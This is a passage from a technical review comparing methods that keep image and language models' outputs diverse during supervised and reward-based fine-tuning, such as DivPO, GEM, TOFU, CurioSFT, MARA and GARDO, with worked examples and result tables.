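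Tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium measured diversity as the average distance between images for the same prompt, using DINOv3, an image-recognition network. With RAM and the GenEval reward, RefMix raised diversity from 0.059 to 0.101 and the reward from 0.822 to 0.837. With AWM, it raised diversity from 0.049 to 0.132 but lowered the reward from 0.815 to 0.799.

These figures reflect two changes, because the RefMix models also used the reference model for the first steps when generating the test images. In the next table, all models used NFT and generated the test images without the reference model.

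| | PickScore, reward / diversity | GenEval, reward / diversity | Text accuracy, reward / diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NFT | 22.41 / 0.093 | 0.718 / 0.100 | 0.933 / 0.102 |
| RefMix | 22.42 / 0.085 | 0.769 / 0.076 | 0.942 / 0.069 |
| Stored reference images | 19.70 / 0.079 | 0.334 / 0.096 | 0.000 / 0.023 |
| Best half of the stored images | 20.35 / 0.080 | 0.583 / 0.181 | 0.100 / 0.083 |

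Without the reference model's help in generating images, RefMix gave higher rewards but less diversity than ordinary training. It gave more diversity only when the reference model again took the first steps of generation, which gave up some of the extra reward. At the same training reward as the ordinary NFT model, RefMix then had 12 per cent more diversity on PickScore, 44 per cent more on GenEval and 40 per cent more on text accuracy.

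Equal training reward does not guarantee equal quality. In the text task with AWM, RefMix kept accuracy unchanged, but the aesthetic score fell from 4.81 to 4.29 and the HPSv2 preference score fell from 0.176 to 0.148. Kim and colleagues report no human votes. Their ordinary NFT model has a GenEval reward of 0.781 in the main comparison but 0.718 in the table above, a gap larger than most of RefMix's gains.

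DDRL did well by imitating images that the base model had generated in advance, even though the last two rows seem to count against learning from reference samples at all. The results differ because DDRL imitated all the images, whatever their reward, while the NFT experiment compared their rewards with those of the current model's images. As the model improved, more of the reference images fell below the average and got negative weights, so training pushed the model away from the samples that were meant to preserve variety.

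A further experiment supports this explanation. Kim and colleagues replaced the stored images every five updates with new ones from the current model, but this alone did not restore the reward. When they also adjusted the weights to average zero within the stored images and within the fresh ones, the GenEval reward rose from 0.565 to 0.684, still below the 0.718 from ordinary training.

### Rare good responses against common bad ones

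DivPO changes how preference pairs are chosen but keeps the DPO loss. The model writes a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. For a threshold $\rho$, responses in the top $\rho$ per cent of the reward range count as good, and those in the bottom $\rho$ per cent count as bad. DivPO then uses the rarest good response as the preferred one and the most common bad response as the rejected one. Lanchantin and colleagues measured rarity by the probability the model assigns to a response, by word frequency or by another language model's judgement.

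With $\rho = 30$ and these five responses, a reward of at least 0.17 is good and a reward of at most 0.13 is bad:

| Response | Reward | Log-probability | Role in DPO | Role in DivPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | −8 | Preferred | – |
| Q | 0.18 | −15 | – | Preferred |
| R | 0.15 | −9 | – | – |
| S | 0.12 | −7 | – | Rejected |
| T | 0.10 | −12 | Rejected | – |

The first test was inventing random characters, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so often produced the name Astrid. Diversity was measured as the number of different names, cities and occupations divided by the number of correctly formatted outputs. When the models were trained on fresh samples throughout, DivPO scored 54.1 per cent, DPO 8.5 per cent and supervised training on the model's own valid outputs 17.1 per cent. Nearly all outputs from these models were valid, and a separate reward model rated DivPO's at least as highly,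 so this gain does hold at similar quality. The paper's headline figure of 45.6 per cent more diversity is the difference between the DivPO and DPO scores in percentage points, and DivPO's score was more than six times DPO's.

The comparison with the untuned model is less reliable. The untuned model scored 24.1 per cent, but only 46 per cent of its outputs were valid, and a smaller set of outputs contains proportionally fewer repeats. Going by the published percentages, it produced about 1,390 different first names among 4,551 valid outputs, while a model trained once on a fixed set of valid outputs produced about 2,210 among 9,958. The lower ratio after supervised training therefore does not prove that the model's outputs became less diverse.

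In the second test, the models listed five keywords for a story with a given title. With $\rho = 30$, DivPO used 74.6 per cent more distinct words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4 per cent lower. Lanchantin and colleagues also varied DPO's $\beta$ and the sampling temperature, and DivPO was at least as diverse as every alternative at the same reward.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the untuned model turned the keywords into whole stories:

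| Source of the keywords | Different words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| Supervised training on the best response | 704 | 0.1633 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho=10$ | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho=30$ | 814 | 0.1600 |

At $\rho = 10$, DivPO's reward is only 0.0013 below DPO's, but that is about 45% of the 0.0029 that DPO gained over the untuned model. Linear interpolation between the untuned model and DPO gives about 734 words at DivPO's reward, so DivPO's 737 words are barely an improvement. The diversity gain at equal quality is therefore convincing for short lists but weak for full stories.

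DivPO's main drawback is that it requires sampling and scoring many responses, 100 per prompt in the keyword test. Lanchantin and colleagues did not add a supervised loss to it. Adding one on DivPO's preferred responses would train the model to imitate rare good answers instead of the single best one. This should reduce the model's diversity less, but the loss would still favour one response per prompt.

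### Supervised losses that spare other tokens

A second group of remedies changes the supervised loss itself. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, start from the fact that the ordinary loss takes probability from every token except the one in the sample. If the sample continues "I like" with "coffee", training also makes "tea" less likely. Their method, GEM, takes more from the tokens the model currently favours and less from the unlikely ones. For a sample token $i$, one step changes the logits in proportion to

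$$\Delta z_i = 1-q_i, \qquad \Delta z_j = -q_j \ \text{ for } j \ne i, \qquad q_j \propto \pi_j^{1/\beta}$$

The parameter $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. At $\beta=1$ this is the ordinary loss, and the experiments used 0.7. Suppose the third of four tokens is the one in the sample:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
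| Change with the ordinary loss | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.80 | −0.10 |
| Change with GEM, $\beta=0.7$ | −0.46 | −0.31 | +0.83 | −0.06 |
| Change with GEM, $\beta=0$ | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

At $\beta=0$, only the model's current favourite loses probability, and training on the token stops once the sample's token has become the favourite.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback responses with GEM and with the ordinary loss. GEM raised entropy from 0.42 to 0.76 and pass@100 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 75.5 to 82.5 per cent. The models' direct answers were about equally good, at 32.7 per cent for the ordinary loss and 32.6 per cent for GEM. Training takes about as long with GEM as with the ordinary loss.

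Part of the gain may come from temperature. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as an ordinary supervised loss computed at temperature $\beta$. With unlimited training, a GEM model sampled at temperature 1 would therefore give flatter probabilities than its training data. For example, if one word follows a phrase 90 per cent of the time in the data and another follows it 10 per cent of the time, GEM's targets at $\beta=0.7$ are 82 and 18 per cent. A model trained with the ordinary loss would give the same probabilities when sampled at temperature 1.43. Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that real fine-tuning stops well before this point, so GEM produces different weights from ordinary training. Even so, the fairest baseline for GEM is an ordinary model sampled at the higher temperature.

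Their own loss, TOFU, adds a second correction. It multiplies GEM's gradient for each token by

$$g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

where $p$ is the model's probability of the token in the sample. With $\gamma=2$, this factor is 0.03 at $p=0.9$ and 1.22 at $p=0.1$. A token that the model already expects therefore has very little influence, while a rare pattern in the data counts about 40 times as much.

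The table shows results for OLMo-2-13B after training on Alpaca and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on mathematics. Lower Self-BLEU means more varied outputs. A language model judged quality on a scale from 0 to 5, and coverage is pass@k.

| | Short stories, self-BLEU / quality | Short instructions, self-BLEU / quality | GSM8K, coverage / average success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.3 / 3.7 | 13.9 / 3.8 | – |
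| Ordinary loss | 24.5 / 4.8 | 45.0 / 4.3 | 81.7 / 60.1 |
| GEM | 13.2 / 4.6 | 27.0 / 4.1 | 76.2 / 61.5 |
| TOFU | 11.9 / 4.6 | 21.3 / 4.1 | 88.0 / 46.8 |

TOFU was more varied than GEM at equal judged quality on both writing tests. Both methods scored 0.2 points lower on quality than the ordinary loss, but their gain in diversity was much larger. The loss of quality was greater in mathematics. TOFU raised the share of GSM8K problems solved at least once by 6 points, but the average success rate of its attempts fell by 13 points. That trade-off helps a developer who can check many answers but hurts one who shows users a single answer. GEM solved fewer of the same problems at least once than the ordinary loss did, so a flatter output distribution doesn't necessarily lead to more solved problems.

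### Why entropy on every token can fail

A more direct approach adds a bonus for token entropy to the supervised loss. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning While Staying Curious*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1's solutions as supervised samples. A small coefficient on the bonus hardly changed the entropy. A coefficient of 0.06 raised entropy but did not improve pass@32, and 0.08 or more made entropy explode.

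The entropy bonus is, apart from a constant, a penalty on the KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. It therefore rewards uncertainty about the next digit of a calculation as much as uncertainty about which method to try, and in a long solution the resulting errors can accumulate. Suppose a problem can be solved only by a method that the model uses in 1 per cent of its attempts, so that pass@32 is 0.28. Raising the method's share to 5 per cent would lift pass@32 to 0.81. But if the bonus also gives each of 1,000 other tokens a 0.3 per cent chance of being a fatal mistake, only 5 per cent of solutions avoid such mistakes, and pass@32 drops to 0.08. Real models sometimes notice and correct mistakes, so this example overstates the harm, but it shows how entropy can rise while the chance of finding an answer falls.

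Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in general knowledge. Average accuracy on three tests outside mathematics was 51.3 per cent with the ordinary loss, 50.4 per cent with the entropy bonus on every token, and 52.3 per cent with the bonus on only the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy.

Their method, CurioSFT, makes this selection gradual. A slowly updated copy of the model serves as a teacher, and a higher temperature flattens its predictions. The temperature at each token is chosen to raise the teacher's entropy $H$ by

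$$\Delta = \frac{0.5}{1+e^{-2(H-1.2)}}$$

subject to upper and lower limits on the temperature. A nearly certain token with $H=0.05$ has a target increase of 0.05, and an open choice with $H=2$ has one of 0.42. The model then trains on the ordinary supervised loss plus a penalty for differing from the teacher. Raising the temperature keeps the tokens in the same order, so plausible alternatives gain much more probability than absurd ones.

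*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) uses a simpler rule, adding $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ to the loss on a token only where the model's two or three most likely tokens have a low combined probability. Here $p$ is the probability of the token in the sample. For example, the term may apply where the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.20, but probably not where they have 0.97 and 0.02.

With the weight of 1 that Chen and colleagues use in all their experiments, training on the combined loss still raises $p$ towards 1, although they describe the term as pushing $p$ towards one half. The slope of the combined loss, $-1/p + 2p - 1$, is negative for every $p$ below 1. The term only changes the speed, by multiplying the ordinary slope of $-1/p$ by $(1-p)(1+2p)$, which is 1 at $p=0.5$ and 0.28 at $p=0.9$. SED-SFT therefore works much like TOFU, by weakening the imitation of tokens that the model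 already expects.

### Diversity before reinforcement learning

Both studies then applied GRPO to the tuned models, which tests whether the preserved variety is useful. The table gives average accuracy on their mathematics benchmarks after supervised training and again after GRPO. DFT, an earlier method, gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, while TOFU does the reverse.

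| Supervised loss | Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.5 → 53.7 | 43.3 → 56.0 | 22.3 → 35.7 |
| DFT | 48.4 → 54.4 | 54.2 → 55.4 | 25.4 → 31.0 |
| GEM | 49.3 → 56.2 | 40.9 → 55.5 | 20.6 → 32.7 |
| CurioSFT | 51.0 → 58.7 | – | – |
| SED-SFT | – | 42.3 → 57.2 | 22.0 → 37.7 |

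CurioSFT was more accurate both before and after GRPO, so its greater diversity did not reduce accuracy. After GRPO, it beat the ordinary loss by 5.0 points on this model, 2.3 on Qwen3-4B and 2.0 on Llama-3.1-8B. Each supervised training step took 25 per cent longer with CurioSFT. GEM had much higher entropy than CurioSFT (0.66 against 0.43) but lower accuracy, which again suggests that where the entropy occurs matters more than how much there is.

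SED-SFT began with slightly lower accuracy than the ordinary loss and finished with higher accuracy. But the 2.1-point gain on Llama depended on applying the extra term to the least certain 30 per cent of tokens. With 20 or 50 per cent, the gain was less than 0.1 points, and with 80 per cent, accuracy fell below that of the ordinary loss. These tests used the same average as the main result, so part of the gain may come from picking the best setting.

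The two studies reached opposite results on GEM. After GRPO, it performed better than the ordinary loss in the first study but worse on both models in the second. Wang and colleagues started from a pretrained model and used 46,000 long solutions and 500 steps of GRPO. Chen and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions and used 20,000 examples and about 2,000 problems for GRPO. Their GEM models also had lower accuracy before GRPO, and the training may have been too short to make up the difference. These differences in design prevent a firm conclusion.

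Choosing a supervised model by accuracy alone can lead to a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. In the second study, DFT was easily the most accurate method after supervised training but the least accurate after GRPO, on both models. On the Llama model, its self-BLEU (higher means less diverse) was 51.3, compared with 43.1 for the ordinary loss and 35.6 for SED-SFT.

All these tests ran the two kinds of training in sequence. GEM, TOFU, CurioSFT and SED-SFT could replace the supervised term in a combined objective, but the experiments did not test this. Klypa and Cherednichenko leave open even the question of how TOFU affects later reinforcement learning.

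### A reward that makes good answers equally likely

MARA leaves the training algorithm alone and corrects the reward, so that the target distribution no longer inherits the reference model's preference among good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues choose an anchor $z$, a good answer that the reference model produces often. Every other good answer $y$ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

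while bad answers keep their original reward. In the reverse KL target, the added term exactly cancels the lower reference probability of $y$.

Suppose A and B are correct, C is wrong, and the reference model produces A 15 times as often as B. With $\beta=0.1$, MARA raises the reward of B from 1 to $1+0.1\log 15 = 1.27$.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Target with reverse KL | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00003 |
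| Target with reverse KL and MARA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00001 |
| Target with forward KL | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Target with forward KL and the same correction | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The last row applies to a supervised loss on reference samples. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA is effective with either a reverse or a forward KL penalty, but its formula is exact only for the reverse KL. Under the forward KL, it overcorrects in this example, making B more than three times as likely as A. A developer who combines MARA with a supervised loss would need a smaller bonus for rare answers.

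GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language models, using tasks with and without checkable answers, and on a model that designs molecules. They report more diversity without a loss of quality. MARA adds little computation, because training with a KL penalty already computes the reference probabilities.

Two limits follow from the formula. The rule can only reward answers that the model samples, and B would be missing from most groups of eight. The formula also treats every wording as a separate answer, and longer answers tend to get larger bonuses because their probabilities are lower. If a correct answer had 100 extra tokens, each lowering the log-probability by 0.3, they would add 3 to its bonus at $\beta=0.1$, three times the reward for being correct. At $\beta=0.001$ they would add 0.03. For long texts, rewards should therefore compare kinds of answer rather than exact wordings, or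 at least control for length.

### Matching a distribution over a group

Other methods directly set a target for how often each kind of output should appear. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) introduces DMPO for language models. DMPO builds a target distribution over the whole group of sampled answers and trains the model to match it, rather than giving each answer an advantage as GRPO does. This approximates minimising a forward KL divergence.

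The difference shows in the example with A, B and C. Suppose a group contains each answer once. GRPO gives A and B the same advantage, +0.71, and C −1.41. In the simplest form of group matching, the target is one half each for A and B and zero for C, and the training signal is the target minus the model's current share:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current share within the group | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
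| Target share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Training signal | −0.10 | +0.46 | −0.36 |

A loses probability even though it is correct, because the model already produces it too often. The signal disappears once the group matches its target, whereas reward training without a penalty does not maintain this balance. *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes GRPO's narrowing to the mode-seeking nature of the reverse KL. The theory of target distributions makes that explanation doubtful, but the remedy does not depend on it.

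TMPO applies group matching to the denoising paths of image models instead of the finished images. Two paths can end in almost the same picture, so a balanced set of paths does not ensure a balanced set of images. Text has a milder version of this problem, since two answers can differ only in wording. In both cases, the matching covers only the sampled group, so a kind of output that never appears in a group gets no direct support.

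*MaD-RL* (2026) rewards a model for matching a chosen distribution over five categories, such as the languages of its mathematics solutions. Before tuning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote almost all its solutions in English and almost all its programs in Python, so reinforcement learning would have had little else to reinforce. The researchers therefore first trained the model on supervised samples so that it could produce all five categories, then used a KL penalty to keep it close to that version.

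In this method, a supervised loss adds diversity before a reward maintains it. The supervised stage worked as preparation because its samples differed from what the model usually generates. Both this method and the reward scaling proposed by Sinha and colleagues count categories rather than exact wordings. The developer must therefore decide which differences to count, and the reward does not preserve the others.

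DPH-RL, the method of Li and colleagues, protects the initial model's variety without needing a list of categories, but it does not correct that model's imbalances.

### Changes to reward training for image models

GARDO applies its penalty for leaving the reference model only to images whose reward looks unreliable, so that the penalty does not hold back improvements the reward measures accurately. It also raises the reward of good images that differ from the rest of their group.

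Limiting that rule to good images is important because a bonus for being different can outweigh poor quality if it applies to every image. Suppose an image has a reward advantage of −0.3 because it lacks a requested object, and a diversity advantage of +2 because it looks unlike anything else in the group. Adding the two with a diversity weight of 0.2 gives +0.1, so training reinforces the mistake. A rule that multiplies only positive advantages by a diversity factor leaves this image at −0.3.

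Kim and colleagues tested an additive bonus inspired by GARDO, with weights from 0.1 to 0.2. On GenEval, it raised diversity but lowered the reward. GARDO's own rule amplifies good images and includes the selective penalty, so the result shows the danger of an additive bonus more than a weakness of GARDO.

DRIFT generates more images than it needs and trains on a subset whose rewards are close together, so that a few unusually high rewards don't dominate the update. Suppose five images have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. The last has an advantage of +1.94 and the others are all below average, so training concentrates on that one image. If DRIFT drops it, the two images with rewards of 0.6 each have an advantage of +1, and training supports both.

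Kim and colleagues' version of the rule generated 48 or 72 images per prompt and kept the 24 closest together in DINOv3's feature space. On GenEval, this improved both reward and diversity over ordinary NFT, but it required generating two or three times as many images. An image with an unusually high reward may also be the only example of a rare and good kind, and the rule would discard it. In its own tests, DRIFT also came out ahead on both reward and diversity.

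D2-Align instead corrects the reward model without changing its weights. It learns a correction in the feature space that the reward model uses to compare image and prompt, and applies this correction during tuning. The correction is meant to remove a systematic bias, such as one toward glossy pictures, that has little to do with the prompt.

Even a small bias of this kind can remove a whole style. If a glossy portrait scores 0.36 and an equally faithful charcoal drawing scores 0.31, the reverse KL target at $\beta=0.01$ multiplies the portrait's probability relative to the drawing's by $e^5$, or about 150. Removing the bias restores the reference model's ratio between the two. This approach suits the loss of artistic styles that Flow-GRPO caused on FLUX.1-dev, and it counters both reward hacking and the loss of diversity. It cannot make a style more common than it was in the reference model,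 and it helps only with biases that the learned correction captures.

GARDO, DRIFT and D2-Align change the reward, the penalty or the selection of the model's own images instead of adding a supervised loss. Any of them could be combined with a denoising loss on real images, like the one in DDRL. Such a combination would test whether a better reward reduces the need for supervised samples, which cannot be determined by testing the methods separately.

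### Supervised weight, sample caps and early stopping

The experiments don't establish a supervised weight that works in general. Neither the DPO sweep nor the test of SRFT's weights measured how the weight affected the variety of correct or preferred outputs.

RefMix tests a related choice, the share of a pool that comes partly from the reference model. With a tenth of the steps assigned to the reference model, shares of 25, 50 and 75 per cent gave GenEval rewards between 0.814 and 0.820. At 100 per cent, diversity rose to 0.238 but the reward fell to 0.586. A wide range of mixtures therefore worked, as long as some samples came entirely from the current model. This supports mixing sources, but the share of a pool is not the same as a supervised weight, because each image's influence on training still depended on its reward.

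The modified supervised losses may work better than a loss with one fixed coefficient. TOFU and SED-SFT raise a token's probability less strongly as the model learns it. This addresses the objection that a constant supervised loss keeps sharpening the model after the preference loss has faded. Their results justify trying such a loss in a combined objective, but they do not yet show that it would protect against reward hacking. That protection may require strongly raising the probability of samples the model already knows.

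Capping the number of correct samples per prompt limits the influence of easy problems, and it raised accuracy in *Aletheia*. Its effect on diversity depends on which samples are kept. If 15 of every 16 correct answers use the same method, five chosen at random will include the rarer method only 28 per cent of the time. Searching 16 correct answers for the rarest one, as DivPO does, will find the rarer method 64 per cent of the time. A random cap therefore balances the data across prompts but, unlike selection by rarity, doesn't balance the answers to each prompt.

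Early stopping is the simplest remedy because it requires only saved versions of the model, so it is the baseline that more elaborate methods have to beat. In Kim and colleagues' NFT runs, reward rose and diversity fell throughout training on all three tasks, so every earlier version offered more variety at a lower reward. Halving the training also seems to have reduced DanceGRPO's reward hacking in the video experiments.

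The training reward is not enough on its own to decide when to stop training. Every 50 steps, Lanchantin and colleagues checked their models for inventing characters, and they kept the version with the highest share of valid outputs. The model trained with DPO on fresh samples reached 99.99 per cent validity, but its diversity fell to 8.5 per cent. Counting the different names would have revealed the loss, and might have led them to keep an earlier version with almost the same validity and many more distinct characters.
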